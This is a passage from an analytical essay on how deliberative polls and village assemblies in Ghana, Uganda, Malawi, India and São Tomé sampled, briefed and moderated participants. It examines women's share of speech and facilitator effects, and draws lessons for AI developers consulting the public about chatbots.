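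These polls also had few absentees, which limits the error from losing them. That error equals the absentees' share of the sample multiplied by the gap between them and the participants. In Tamale, 14% of those interviewed stayed away, so even an 18-point gap would have shifted the starting result by less than 3 points. In Bududa, where about 4% stayed away, a 33-point gap would have shifted it by about 1.4 points. With attendance of 55%, as in Kampala, an 18-point gap would shift the result by about 8 points. High attendance is therefore better evidence of a representative sample than the absence of significant differences between participants and absentees.

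Neither kind of evidence helps with people who were never interviewed. The surplus of men in Uganda arose when interviewers chose whom to interview, so comparing participants with absentees could not have exposed it. That fault is easy to spot because roughly half of a population is female. A skew in opinions is harder to spot because no census records what people in Bududa think about resettlement. A sample can therefore pass the usual test of attitudinal representativeness while missing an entire section of opinion.

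The Malawi sample may have missed the people with the most at stake. According to Ahuja, interviewers in Nyachikadza worked only in two census areas, because these were officially registered. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 study, which describes a random draw of five group villages out of nine. If Ahuja is right, the sample left out unregistered areas of Nyachikadza, where the government had forbidden people to live. Residents of those areas may well have viewed the government differently from residents of registered ones. On Participedia, the organisers argue that the sample is representative because households were chosen at random and virtually everyone agreed to take part, but that reasoning applies only to households that could have been selected.

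Tamale has a milder version of the problem. Chirawurah and colleagues acknowledge that the city's very rapid growth makes sampling difficult. An official roster is most likely to miss recent arrivals, who may also have the worst access to water and toilets.

A better check would use information from outside the poll. Organisers could compare all the people they interviewed with a recent census, and include a few opinion questions from a larger random survey such as Afrobarometer. If the answers differed a lot from that survey's, organisers would know before anyone began to deliberate that something had gone wrong. But this check would still not detect households that the census also missed.

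### When recruitment moves online

Most AI consultations recruit over the internet, so they miss people who are offline. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, about a quarter of the world's population. Only 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Women and rural residents were more likely than men and city dwellers to be offline.

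The calculation for absentees also applies to people who are offline. In a country where 77% of people are offline and their opinions differ from internet users' by 18 points, even a perfect random sample of internet users would be off by about 14 points, more than five times the error from the same gap in Tamale. Weighting by age, sex and region would remove only the part of the gap that those traits explain.

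Phones reach more people than computers do, but organisers can't assume that every adult has a working one. In Butaleja, support for flood warnings by text message fell after deliberation, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to unreliable electricity and phone signals. Where a family shares a phone, whoever answers it controls who hears about the invitation. Interviewers in Uganda had the same problem on the doorstep, but a caller can't see who else is at home.

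Language can exclude people just as early. The Ugandan and Ghanaian interviewers asked questions aloud, and the Malawi team prepared its materials in Chichewa, the local language. A written invitation in English would have excluded many of the same people before the first question. OpenAI's English prompts also excluded people this way. Automatic translation removes this barrier for people who can read and already have a device.

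Quotas on commercial panels do not solve these problems, because organisers can fill a quota for older rural women only with those who are online and take surveys for money. A high response rate among panel members gives little information about people outside the panel.

A developer could combine the two methods by recruiting people at home, then lending them devices or bringing them to a school or clinic with an internet connection. This would keep the random sample and still let participants talk to people in other districts or countries. It would cost more than a panel, particularly for a whole country. Each of the four polls covered a single city or district, so their samples represent Tamale or Bududa, not Ghana or Uganda. Fishkin and colleagues mention a later poll in Tanzania that recruited nationally, so the method can work on that scale, but interviewers then have to reach households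 all over the country.

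## Informing participants and choosing the questions

More than a quarter of participants in the Tamale poll had never been to school, so the organisers could not rely on a written briefing. They showed videos, asked the survey questions aloud and let participants question experts in person. Participants learned, but at the end they still got fewer than two out of five factual questions right on average. They also rated all 40 proposals as important both before and after deliberation, largely because the committee that set the agenda had picked proposals that few people would oppose.

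### Briefing people who cannot read

The poll covered food and livelihoods on the first day, and water and sanitation on the second. According to Chirawurah and colleagues, each day began with a 15-minute video version of the briefing. Participants then discussed the proposals in 15 groups and questioned a panel of experts. The moderators were graduate students who knew the local language.

Participedia's *Tamale Deliberative Poll (Ghana)* (2016) instead reports that the groups spoke English and suggests that this limited what they learned. English seems unlikely given who the moderators were, but Chirawurah and colleagues do not state which language the groups used.

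Chen (2020), in *How deliberative designs empower citizens’ voices*, analysed the transcripts of the discussions and the video, which Chen says is 21 minutes long. About 20 people speak in the video, including academics, officials, a nurse, a toilet attendant, a water seller and a housewife who gardens in her backyard. Chen argues that this mixture gave participants practical as well as scientific knowledge. For example, a car wash operator describes a way of recycling water.

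The speakers were varied, but the video was not obviously balanced. Most of them describe how bad things are or recommend a remedy. None on Chen's list defends growing vegetables with untreated wastewater, although a great many people in Tamale survived by doing so and one of the proposals was to ban it. At the end, a narrator summarises arguments for and against some of the proposals. The arguments for include less disease and cheaper healthcare, while those against are mostly practical difficulties, such as the need for extra energy or for people to change their habits.

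The video also had an average of only 45 seconds per proposal, even with a separate fifteen minutes for each day. Viewers have to remember what they watched or ask a neighbour, whereas they could reread a printed briefing.

The expert panels gave participants a chance to fill the gaps. The transcripts do not name the experts, so Chen identified them from how moderators addressed them. On the first day they were the presiding member of the assembly that governs Tamale and a professor from the University for Development Studies, which organised the poll. The presiding member returned on the second day with a university official and two professors. Participants could therefore question their local government directly, which is valuable, but Chen's list again includes nobody who made a living from wastewater.

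Spoken surveys have a drawback too, because the interviewer hears the answers even though they are confidential. A participant who thinks vegetables grown with wastewater are fine may not want to admit this to someone from the university whose staff have just spent two days talking about cholera. Recorded questions with picture buttons would let people who cannot read answer more privately.

Smaller deliberations elsewhere in Africa have used slower and richer methods, several of which Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke (2026), in *Deliberative Democracy in Africa*, describe:

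- In Kampala in 2022, a 15-member citizens' jury considered whether researchers should be able to use electronic medical records. A drama team performed ten-minute plays in English and Luganda about the benefits and the risks.
- In Mali in 2006, 45 farmers spent five days on genetically modified cotton. They heard 14 expert witnesses and could call them back after discussing what they had said.
- In Malawi's Salima district in 2020, jurors spent about ten weeks visiting projects paid for by a local development fund and interviewing the people involved.

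These methods would be expensive with 200 people, but plays would be fairly easy to film. They might suit a deliberation about chatbots particularly well. People in Tamale knew from experience what a water shortage was like, whereas someone who has never used a chatbot would need to see one give a good answer and a bad one.

### How much participants learned

The surveys included five multiple-choice questions, which participants answered before and after deliberation.

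| Subject of the question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in Tamale compared with other cities | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| The disease that kills most people in Ghana | 31.0% | 46.5% |
| Tamale's population density compared with the region's | 8.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of Tamale with drinkable water every day | 21.6% | 37.6% |
| Share of people using open drains, paid toilets or open defecation | 40.0% | 45.3% |
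| Average | 25.1% | 37.5% |

Chirawurah and colleagues write that all five scores rose significantly, but their table shows that the last did not (p = 0.205). A change at least that large would appear about one time in five even if nobody had learned anything. The rise in the average, however, is far too large to be chance.

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. At least one question offered five options, and if every question did, random guessing would score 20%. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, the share who knew would be (0.375 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 22%, up from about 6% before. This estimate is rough. Only 8.6% answered the population density question correctly, which is worse than guessing, so some people must have had a wrong answer in mind or declined to choose.

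It is fair to call participants better informed than before, but calling them "informed" without qualification overstates what they learned. After two days largely about health, more than half could not identify malaria as the country's leading cause of death.

However, the questions are a poor test of what participants needed to know. They didn't need Tamale's population density to decide whether to accept fewer vegetables so that they are clean. They had much more need to know how wastewater spreads cholera, or how much of the city's food depends on wastewater, but none of the five questions covered either. A developer could avoid this by writing questions about the facts each option depends on. In a deliberation on medical chatbots, for example, the developer might ask participants whether a chatbot can tell that a user has left out a symptom.

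The overall gain is evidence against Russell Hardin's view that deliberation is for intellectuals, but most participants had been to school, and the published average combines them with those who had not. The people who most needed the video, those who had never been to school, were also underrepresented. According to Participedia, they made up 27.9% of participants, compared with 40.6% in the census.

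Asking participants whether they liked the briefing cannot replace a test. According to Participedia, every one of them found the briefing materials valuable.

### Why every proposal scored highly

Participants rated each proposal from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 10 (extremely important). Chirawurah and colleagues report that 28 of the 40 ratings changed significantly. They give this as 72.5%, although 28 out of 40 is 70%, and only 27 are marked as significant in their table. The 28th may be the rating for environmentally friendly toilets in all houses, where the change narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The exact count matters little, because chance alone would produce only about two significant results in 40 tests.

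| Proposal | Before | After | Change | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public education on cholera | 9.46 | 9.71 | +0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Systematic mosquito control | 9.09 | 9.52 | +0.43 | 7 | 2 |
| Ban on untreated wastewater for gardening | 8.53 | 9.09 | +0.56 | 27 | 22 |
| Training for backyard gardens | 7.14 | 8.34 | +1.20 | 39 | 36 |
| Mobile phone information for farmers | 7.71 | 7.65 | −0.06 | 37 | 39 |
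| Ban on plastic carrier bags | 6.79 | 7.64 | +0.85 | 40 | 40 |

All but one of the 40 ratings went up, by an average of 0.44 points. Participants may have had good reasons to take every problem more seriously, but spending a weekend on a city's problems could also make people more enthusiastic about anything that might help. The rise in support for the wastewater ban is therefore less impressive than it looks, since it was only 0.12 points more than the average increase.

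The ratings also show a ceiling effect: those that started near the top of the scale had little room to rise. The rating for cholera education could rise by at most 0.54 points, and it rose by 46% of that. The rating for training for backyard gardens rose the most, but it could have risen by 2.86 points and rose by 42% of that. As a share of the possible increase, the two ratings rose by about the same amount.

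The order of the proposals is more informative than their ratings. Eight of the final top ten concerned disease and hygiene, and 18 of the 40 proposals moved by at least five places. But only 0.08 points separated second place from sixth, so the exact order is not very meaningful. The poll gives a fair idea of what participants wanted first, but little idea of what they would give up to get it.

One question did involve a trade-off. An answer of 0 meant that farms should grow as many vegetables as possible, even with wastewater from toilets, and 10 meant that they should use only clean water, even if they grew fewer vegetables. The average answer rose from 9.04 to 9.53. Chirawurah and colleagues treat this as a substantial change because nearly all the averages fell in the top half of the scale, and half a point is a tenth of that five-point range.

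The question posed a real trade-off, but participants had mostly made up their minds before they arrived. It left out how many vegetables the city would lose, though someone might accept a 5% cut and reject a 50% one. It also left out who would go hungry.

The Ugandan polls show that participants with little schooling will become less supportive of a proposal when they see what it would require. Fishkin and colleagues report that in Butaleja, the share who thought it important for communities to clear silt from riverbeds themselves fell from 55% to 42%, and support for communities maintaining their own water channels fell from 78% to 67%. The discussions had made people more aware of the machinery and labour involved. When asked to choose between roads and bridges, participants moved on average from slightly preferring bridges to slightly preferring roads.

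These Ugandan proposals specified who would do the work. In Tamale, 29 of the 40 proposals began with "promote", "provide" or "encourage", usually without naming anyone who would pay. The ban on plastic bags, which would have inconvenienced almost every shopper, received the lowest rating.

### How participants reasoned

High ratings could come from people who had thought carefully or from people who agreed with everything. The transcripts help distinguish the two. Chen divided them into 3,083 speech acts, each consisting of everything a participant says before someone else speaks. Two coders classified 422 speech acts from two randomly chosen groups by hand, and software classified the rest. Chen's main results come from the hand-coded speech acts.

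Of the 320 speech acts that expressed an opinion, 90.3% included some reasoning. Just over a third of those with reasoning also set a condition, questioned an assumption or suggested a change. For example, one participant supported training in backyard poultry farming only if agricultural advisers would come and guide people. These results are good evidence against the idea that people with little education cannot give reasons.

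Participants also disagreed about the wastewater ban. Some supported it because they blamed wastewater for cholera. One opponent argued that "we eat such vegetables always and nothing happens", and added that they were cheaper. In the longer excerpts on clean water that Chirawurah and colleagues print, every speaker favours it, though one accepts that a ban would "end people's jobs".

Chen's coding records whether people gave a reason but not whether the reason was true or relevant, so the claim that nothing happens to those who eat the vegetables counts as one. Participants seem to have spent much more time stating opinions than answering one another. Only 38 of the 422 speech acts were responses to someone else, although 37 of those had some substance. Chen thanks Fishkin for sharing the data and encouraging the research, so the study is not a fully independent check.

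There is also statistical evidence of reasoning. Answers to the trade-off question accounted for about 9% of the variation in support for the wastewater ban before deliberation and about 23% afterwards. People's answers to the two questions had become more closely related, as one would expect if they had thought about the connection, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

It is harder to tell how much of the reasoning came from the video. In the group Chen describes most closely, participants agreed with the video's speakers that backyard farming was a good idea, then added that the city would have to train people. The proposal for backyard garden training also had the largest rise in ratings. The video may have persuaded people, or they may have convinced one another that home-grown vegetables were safer. Organisers could find out by showing different groups different versions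 of the video.

Some participants worried that people would run off with the money from a loan scheme, and suggested local savings centres, known as *susu*, where people deposit their own money. The final survey included only the original proposals, so it could not record how many people preferred this idea.

### Who chose the options

An advisory committee of 11 people set the agenda in Tamale. Its members were a chief, who represented traditional authority, and people from two NGOs, a regional development authority, the city assembly and universities in Ghana and abroad. Residents had some earlier influence through community consultations in 2014, which identified the poll's two broad themes, according to the ResilientAfrica Network. But the committee decided which proposals to include, and Chirawurah and colleagues list no group of vegetable growers or market traders among its members'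 affiliations.

Chirawurah and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments in favour of the proposals were mostly stronger than those against. They attribute this to the committee's success in finding practical measures for urgent problems. They also want decision makers on the committee, because officials who help choose the options are more likely to act on the results.

This creates a conflict of interest. Officials have little reason to include proposals that would embarrass their own institution, such as taking waste collection away from the city assembly. In Tamale, the assembly's presiding member sat on the committee, and someone holding that office also appeared in the video and on both expert panels. The ResilientAfrica Network announced that members of parliament and the regional minister would also watch the event, which may have discouraged criticism.

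Loosely worded options also leave the results open to interpretation. The West Africa Resilience Innovation Lab's *Eco-Safe Toilet Technology for Efficient Waste Management, Water Recycling and Reuse* (2026), a policy brief from the poll's organisers, cites the high ratings for environmentally friendly toilets to support one particular design. Participants had rated the general idea, and no proposal compared this design with the rival Bio Toilet, which the brief criticises for using too much water. The brief also concedes that banning untreated wastewater may not be practical, although the ban was one of the hardest choices participants had discussed.

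A separate body can check those who run the event. The Malian deliberation, for example, had an oversight panel as well as planning committees. Participants can also set part of the agenda. At a 2025 citizens' assembly in The Gambia, the 30 members identified six priority areas before drafting recommendations. However, Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke criticise the assembly's central question for assuming that everyone already agreed on the goals of restoring land and developing the economy.

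A developer that asked people to rate "the chatbot should be honest" or "the chatbot should protect children" would probably get averages above 9 in any country, and would learn very little. It would learn more by asking about trade-offs. For example, participants could choose how many wrong diagnoses they would accept so that people a day's journey from a clinic could get some advice. Small open discussions before the poll could add options that the developer had not considered. The advisory committee should also include people with a reason to object, such as nurses who would treat patients after a chatbot's mistake. Otherwise, the developer could leave out the option it likes least, such as keeping its chatbot out of medicine.

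## Who speaks in the discussions

In the Malawi poll, women spoke less than their share in almost every discussion group where this could be measured, although moderators encouraged them to speak. Recordings of India's village assemblies show a similar gap. A government programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu got far more women to speak at these assemblies, but there is no sign that other villagers took up the women's topics more often or that officials gave them more relevant answers.

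### How to measure speech

Suppose a group has 8 women and 12 men, so women make up 40% of it. If everyone talked equally, women would speak 40% of the words. If women speak only 3,000 of 12,000 words, their share is 25%, which is 15 points below the expected share. The gap looks even larger per person, because women speak 375 words on average and men speak 750.

Equal shares are only a benchmark, since someone whose house has flooded three times may have more to say about floods than a neighbour on higher ground. But such differences should roughly cancel out over many groups, so if women speak less than an equal share in nearly all of them, the cause is probably not just chance.

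People can also talk a lot without having much influence. For *Gender, Deliberation, and Natural Resource Governance* (2023), Clayton, Dulani and colleagues recorded 630 small discussions in Malawi and had an observer pick the most influential member of each group. The correlation between how much people said and whether the observer picked them was 0.42, so the amount of talk accounted for only about 18% of the variation in who was picked.

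Researchers can test whether anyone was listening by checking whether the next speaker stays on the same subject, or whether an official's reply addresses the point. These checks come closer to testing Lynn Sanders's objection that some people go unheard, but they don't show whether listeners changed their minds. Measuring that requires surveys before and after the discussion.

### The discussions in Nsanje

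Ahuja compared expected and actual shares of talk in translated transcripts of the Malawi poll, excluding moderators and anything said in unison. The transcripts identify speakers' sex in only some of the 24 groups. Ahuja gives the number as a third of the groups in one passage and nine in another. Women spoke less than their expected share in all but one of the groups where sex was identified. Their turns were also shorter than men's on average.

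This master's project covers a small number of groups, which may not be typical of the rest. But luck probably doesn't explain the result. If women were equally likely to fall above or below their share in each group, they would fall below it in at least eight of nine groups only 2% of the time, and in at least seven of eight 3.5% of the time.

The moderators' encouragement did not close the gap. It may have narrowed the gap, but there is no way to tell without comparison groups in which moderators gave no encouragement.

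The shortage of women in the sample further reduced their share of the discussion. If women are a quarter of a group and each speaks half as much as a man, they speak one word in seven, although they are about half of the population.

Ahuja also found hostile remarks, despite ground rules that called for respect and barred personal attacks. The groups mixed lowland residents with the upland residents who would have to make room for them if they relocated. When one participant spoke in favour of relocation, another replied, "I would strangle the neck of the person that started this idea". An upland man objected that lowlanders "spread some diseases in our land" whenever they came. A lowland resident claimed that lowlanders were visibly healthier than upland people, and that upland people sold mangoes lowlanders had given them for free.

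In another group, a woman pleaded with the lowlanders to believe that the government wanted the best for them, and the moderator and others laughed. A word count would show that she contributed, but not how the group responded.

Ahuja suggests that such remarks, along with distrust of the government, helped keep opinions from changing, but the evidence for this is weak. Ahuja used software to rate the tone of each group's discussion and found a correlation of 0.26 between tone and change of opinion. With 24 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant.

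Some remarks Ahuja classifies as obstacles are also reasonable arguments. One "defensive" statement, for example, is that lowlanders should not settle in the upland area because it is already short of land. This is a relevant reason, and Chen's coding of the Tamale discussions would presumably have counted it as one. The lowlanders also had reason for their distrust, since the government had withheld social services to make them leave. A moderator who cut off every angry remark could silence the people who stood to lose their homes.

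### Whose concerns come up in Indian villages

Much more evidence on who speaks comes from open village assemblies in India, though these are not deliberative polls. A 1992 constitutional amendment requires every village to hold such an assembly, called a gram sabha, at least twice a year. Villagers can question their elected council there and press for roads, water and other services.

People choose whether to attend these meetings rather than being selected as a sample. They get no balanced briefing or confidential survey, and officials who control benefits that villagers need do much of the talking. The assemblies therefore show how people speak under the usual village hierarchies, which a deliberative poll tries to weaken for a day or two.

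*Who Has Voice in a Deliberative Democracy?* (Ban, Jha and Rao, 2012) investigated whose concerns the assemblies discuss. Interviewers asked one randomly chosen adult in each household to rank the village's problems. The team recorded 127 assemblies in four southern states between 2003 and 2006, then searched the transcripts for the top-ranked problems of 2,488 households in those villages. Officials did 66% of the talking and villagers 34%.

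A household's main concern was most likely to come up when about half the village shared it. Landowners had a small advantage. Owning about five more acres raised the chance that the assembly would discuss a household's concern by about 1.5 percentage points, if the paper's figure of 0.015 is a proportion. *Is Deliberation Equitable?* (Ban and Rao, 2008), an earlier analysis of these meetings, also found an advantage for households with more land.

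Ban and colleagues conclude that the assemblies are broadly representative and that local elites have not captured them. Their evidence is better at showing which subjects were discussed than whose views were heard. Water was the main concern of 38% of those surveyed, and roads were the main concern of another 38%, so an official who brought up a water tank would have matched the concerns of many villagers even without listening to any of them.

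The researchers also found that members of Scheduled Castes and Tribes, groups that India's constitution lists as historically disadvantaged, tended to have different priorities from their neighbours, as did literate villagers. An assembly that follows the typical household's concerns can overlook a minority's concerns even if nobody silences its members. Poor and low-status villagers do speak up, however, and Rao and Sanyal's *Dignity through Discourse* describes how they use the assemblies to seek dignity as well as material help.

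The presidents in two of the transcripts responded very differently to what people said. In a Tamil Nadu village with many castes, one speaker after another asked for drinking water, drains, cement roads, a school or a television room. The president thanked everyone for coming and closed the meeting. In a Karnataka village with fewer castes, a woman complained that the hospital had neither a doctor nor medicines. Others confirmed this, and the president gave the doctors a month to improve.

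Two cases are too few to show that caste made the difference, but Ban and colleagues have stronger evidence that diversity makes agreement harder. When India redrew its southern state borders by language in 1956, it left some areas in a state whose main language most locals did not speak. Villages in those areas now have about three more castes on average than similar villages across the border, and their residents agree less about what the village needs.

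### Getting women to speak, and getting them an answer

*Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2019) found that women in these assemblies were less likely than men to speak, to set the topic of discussion or to get a relevant response from officials.

India reserves some village presidencies for women, and the same article found that female villagers were more likely to be heard where this quota applied. But *Unheard Voices* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2017) reports that female presidents had no discernible effect on women's attendance, or on how often or how long they spoke. It cites a study of five states by the economist Lori Beaman and colleagues, which also found no effect on attendance but did find that women were more likely to speak under a female president.

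*Unheard Voices* is mainly about a different remedy, the Pudhu Vaazhvu Project, which the government of Tamil Nadu launched in 2005. The project organises poor rural women into self-help groups that give them access to credit and job training. A village committee of 10 to 15 members represents the groups and works with the elected council. The hope was that women who had run something together would also be more willing to speak at the assembly.

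The researchers could not assign the programme at random, so they compared 50 villages that had it with 50 that did not. They matched the villages on data from before the programme, including population, poverty and local services. They recorded one assembly in each village, for a total of 3,959 speeches. Software sorted the speeches into 25 topics so the researchers could check whether the next speaker stayed on a villager's subject.

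| Measure | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Share of female voters who attended | 8.5% | About 17% |
| Women's share of villagers' speeches | 38% | 55% to 60% |
| Average length of women's speeches compared with men's (villagers only) | 4 words shorter | 48 words longer |
| Chance that the next speaker stays on the subject, women compared with men | 1 point lower | 1 point lower |
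| Chance that an official's reply is on the subject, women compared with men | Less than 1 point higher | 2 to 3 points higher |

The second row has a range because the paper gives the increase as 17 percentage points in its text and about 22 in its table. Either would be a large change. Unmeasured differences between the villages could explain part of it, but probably not all.

The programme had no measurable effect on whether people responded to women, but a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. The margin of error is about 10 points either way for whether the next speaker stayed on a woman's subject, and about 14 for officials' replies.

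The first column shows that in villages without the programme, women who spoke were about as likely as men to keep the discussion on their subject and to get a relevant reply. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 article, which found women at a disadvantage on both. The evidence that women speak less is therefore stronger than the evidence that people ignore them when they do speak.

The topics women raised also changed. In villages without the programme, they were more likely than men to bring up water, housing and education. In villages with it, they talked much more than men about loans, spending audits and job training, which were all part of the programme's work. The average number of speeches about water fell from 9.3 per assembly to 6.5, and the number about housing fell from 5.1 to 3.1.

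Some of the new speech may have been women reporting on activities the programme had asked them to run. Similarly, if a developer used its own training course to prepare women for a deliberation, they might repeat the course material back to it.

Parthasarathy and colleagues could not tell whether the programme's effects on women differed by caste, because asking speakers about their background would have disrupted the meetings. They also could not separate the effects of credit, training and contact with other women, since the programme provided all three together.

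### Remedies for small groups drawn by lot

The experiment by Clayton and colleagues resembles a deliberative poll more closely than the assemblies do. In August 2022, they worked in 90 villages beside a shrinking forest reserve in southern Malawi. Chiefs gathered about 50 people in each village, so the sample was not random. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,780 of these people to groups of six, with between zero and six women in each group.

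Each group spent about 35 minutes talking about climate change and ways to stop people from cutting down too many trees. Facilitators explained the options with picture cards, then left the members to discuss them.

About 89% of women and 90% of men spoke at least once, but men said more in every kind of mixed group. Having more women in a group did not lead each woman to say significantly more.

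Other members' ratings of women changed with the number of women in the group. Everyone voted in private for the group's most influential person. A lone woman among five men received about half the votes she would have if people had chosen at random. In groups of five women and one man, the gap was 90% smaller. Most of the change came from men's votes.

Clayton and colleagues think this may be because groups with more women spent more time on cooking methods and replanting, subjects on which villagers regard women as knowledgeable. The journal version of the study, *Representation increases women's influence in climate deliberations* (Clayton, Dulani and colleagues, 2026), found that women's presence did not meaningfully affect the groups' decisions. Women and men did not prefer different policies to begin with, so their decisions had little reason to change.

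These results suggest that organisers should avoid putting one or two women in a group of men. If the sample has too few women, they can only do this by leaving other groups almost entirely male. The Butaleja poll had about 74 women in 15 groups. Organisers could have put ten women in each of seven groups, but the other eight groups would have had only four women between them. A quota for women during recruitment avoids this problem.

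Separate groups for women would stop men from taking up most of the time. In the experiment, women in all-female groups spoke no more than women in mixed ones, so separation alone may not get women to speak more. It could still help with subjects women would rather not discuss in front of men, such as contraception. But men would not hear what the women said unless the groups mixed later or reported to a plenary session.

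One possible solution is a speaking queue, in which a moderator or software calls on people in turn, but none of these studies tested one. A queue equalises the number of turns but not their length. If the 8 women and 12 men in the earlier example took equal numbers of turns, but the women's were half as long, women would still produce only 25% of the words. Organisers would need to equalise speaking time as well.

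A rule against interrupting might achieve even less. Clayton and colleagues read about 20,000 statements and found no interruptions and very little open disagreement, but men still talked more.

Payment may help people attend, as it seems to have done in Uganda, but there is no evidence here that it makes them speak. Participants in the forest experiment received only refreshments, and nearly all said something. But two full days ask much more of people than one short discussion, especially of someone who has to arrange childcare.

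The quota for village presidents suggests a different kind of remedy, changing who gives the answers. In a deliberative poll, the nearest equivalent to a president is the panel of experts and officials in the plenary session, since moderators have no benefits to grant. Including more women on the panel might get female participants more relevant answers, and organisers could test this by varying the panel between sessions.

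To judge any of these remedies, organisers need to record who is speaking in every group, including each person's sex and schooling. The transcripts of about 15 groups in Nsanje omit even the speaker's sex, so nobody can tell from them how much the women said.

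## How far facilitators shape the outcome

In two African experiments, researchers assigned facilitators to groups at random and found that a group's conclusion depended partly on its facilitator. In São Tomé and Príncipe, the facilitator accounted for more than a third of the variation in results on many questions. In Kampala, where half the meetings had facilitators trained to be neutral, the share was lower on most topics. But in both places the facilitators themselves reported what their groups had decided. A deliberative poll counts participants' confidential answers instead, and private surveys in São Tomé suggest that this difference matters a lot.

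### How a facilitator can steer a group

Suppose a group is discussing whether a chatbot should suggest treatments. A facilitator who opens by asking what happens when the chatbot is wrong will probably get a different discussion from one who opens by asking how far people live from a clinic. Facilitators also choose whom to call on and when to cut someone off, and some state their own opinion. At the end, if four members favour the idea, two oppose it and two have said nothing, the facilitator can sum this up as agreement or as disagreement.

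Facilitators can influence a group without meaning to, because people may say what they think the person in charge wants to hear.

Persuasion changes what participants think, while fear or politeness changes only what they say in front of others, and a slanted summary changes only the record. A confidential survey would pick up persuasion but should avoid most of the other two effects. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) point out in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* that these influences can also reinforce one another. If some members keep quiet to please the leader, the others hear mostly one side, and it may persuade them.

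### Measuring the effect

To measure how far facilitators shape the outcome, organisers need to assign them to groups at random and have each one lead several groups. If an organiser sends the most experienced facilitator to the district with the angriest residents and the groups there reach unusual conclusions, nobody can tell whether the facilitator or the district was responsible. Random assignment gives each facilitator a similar mix of groups on average. But if 15 facilitators lead only one group each, a difference between two groups could still come from the facilitators or from the members.

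Researchers usually measure the facilitator effect with R², the share of the variation in groups' results that is associated with who led them. Suppose two facilitators each lead 50 groups on a yes-or-no question, and 70% of the first one's groups choose yes, compared with 30% of the second one's. Half of all groups choose yes, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each facilitator's average is 0.2 away from the overall average, so the variance between facilitators is 0.2², or 0.04. R² is 0.04 / 0.25, or 16%. An R² of only 16% can therefore mean a gap of 40 percentage points between two facilitators' results.

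R² is above zero even when facilitators make no difference, because some of them happen to get more agreeable groups. With 25 facilitators and 188 meetings, as in Kampala, chance alone would produce an R² of about 13%. Adjusted R² corrects for this, so it is close to zero when there is no effect and can be negative.

Humphreys and colleagues explain why R² tends to understate leaders' power. In their model, a group left alone would choose an option with probability q. A share α of leaders favour that option, and a leader who dislikes the group's choice can overturn it with probability β. This gives:

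R² = α(1 − α)β² / [p(1 − p)], where p = q(1 − β) + αβ

Here p is the share of groups that end up choosing the option. R² is never larger than β, so it sets a minimum for how often leaders can overturn a choice they dislike. If q and α are both one half, R² equals β², and the 16% in the example would mean that leaders can overturn 40% of the choices they dislike.

A more serious limitation for anyone organising a consultation is that R² measures only differences between leaders. It would be zero if every facilitator pushed every group in the same direction. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from assessing the total effect of leadership. R² also counts desirable influence. A facilitator who gets quiet members to speak may change a group's conclusion as much as one who lectures the group.

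### The experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe

São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum in which citizens met across the country to discuss public policy. The authorities held more meetings per person in less populated districts to give everyone similar access. Researchers assigned discussion leaders to the meetings at random.

Not every leader went to the right meeting. This could have spoiled the experiment if, for example, leaders had swapped meetings to get friendlier towns. The researchers therefore also ran an analysis that replaced each leader who was at the wrong meeting with one drawn at random from those who should have gone.

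Humphreys and colleagues describe the leader effects as extremely large, and differences between places do not seem to explain them. After the researchers controlled for location, the effect was still statistically significant at the 5% level for seven of twelve questions, and at the 10% level for two more. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twelve at the 10% level.

The leader's sex or age affected the results on some questions. When the researchers averaged the results of each leader's meetings so that every leader counted once, sex still had a strong effect on two questions and age on two others. These traits accounted for about 10% to 20% of the variation, but each comparison involved only 30 to 40 leaders.

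It is harder to establish that leaders pulled groups toward their own opinions, because a leader who agrees with a group may have adopted the group's position. Humphreys and colleagues found this explanation convoluted but could not rule it out.

The meetings did not significantly shift the average answers people gave in private, except on the survey question about tax. The average tax rate that people wanted fell from 16% to 11%, but the median stayed at 10%, so the change probably came from a minority who had wanted very high rates.

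This suggests that leaders mostly affected what people said in the meetings or what went into the record. It is not conclusive, because people may have repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent. The average could also have stayed the same because leaders pushed different groups in opposite directions.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that the forum was not a fair test of deliberative polling, because participants selected themselves and leaders were free to argue for their own views. Both objections are reasonable, since people who choose to attend may be unusually willing to follow a leader, or unusually stubborn, and moderators in a deliberative poll are supposed to hide their own views. The Kampala experiment partly addresses these objections, because it started from a random sample and gave half the meetings a neutral facilitator.

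### The meetings in Kampala

In 2018, the Kampala Capital City Authority asked researchers to help it consult residents about a citizens' charter, a public list of commitments on city services. The authority replaced an elected council in 2010, and Uganda's president appoints its executive director.

*Three Facets of Political Inequality* (Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys, 2020) describes a first survey of 2,312 people, most from randomly chosen neighbourhoods and 240 from occupations such as market selling and driving motorcycle taxis. Interviewers knew which sex they needed before they listed a household's members, so they avoided the large surplus of men in the rural Ugandan polls. The sample was still 54% male because taxi drivers are almost all men.

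The researchers then picked two thirds of the neighbourhoods and occupational groups at random to hold meetings. City officials led half the meetings. Survey workers from the Ugandan office of Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation, led the other half after training in how to stay neutral. The 15 officials and 10 survey workers led 188 meetings, each with six to eight people and lasting up to an hour and a half.

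The groups discussed five topics: how locally the city should report its spending, how it should communicate with residents, whether its budget should favour growth or equality, whether to raise fees and taxes to pay for more services, and who should monitor the charter. They also discussed whether the authority was going in the right direction. After each topic, the facilitator reported the group's decision.

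Only 913 (55%) of the 1,656 people invited came, although everyone in the sample had said they were willing to attend. Attendance did not differ by sex or schooling, but wealthier people were slightly less likely to come and politically engaged people were more likely to. Staff asked passers-by of the same sex to replace people who did not turn up, so the meetings also had some self-selected participants. Each meeting had about five invited people on average, and the other one to three members were probably passers-by.

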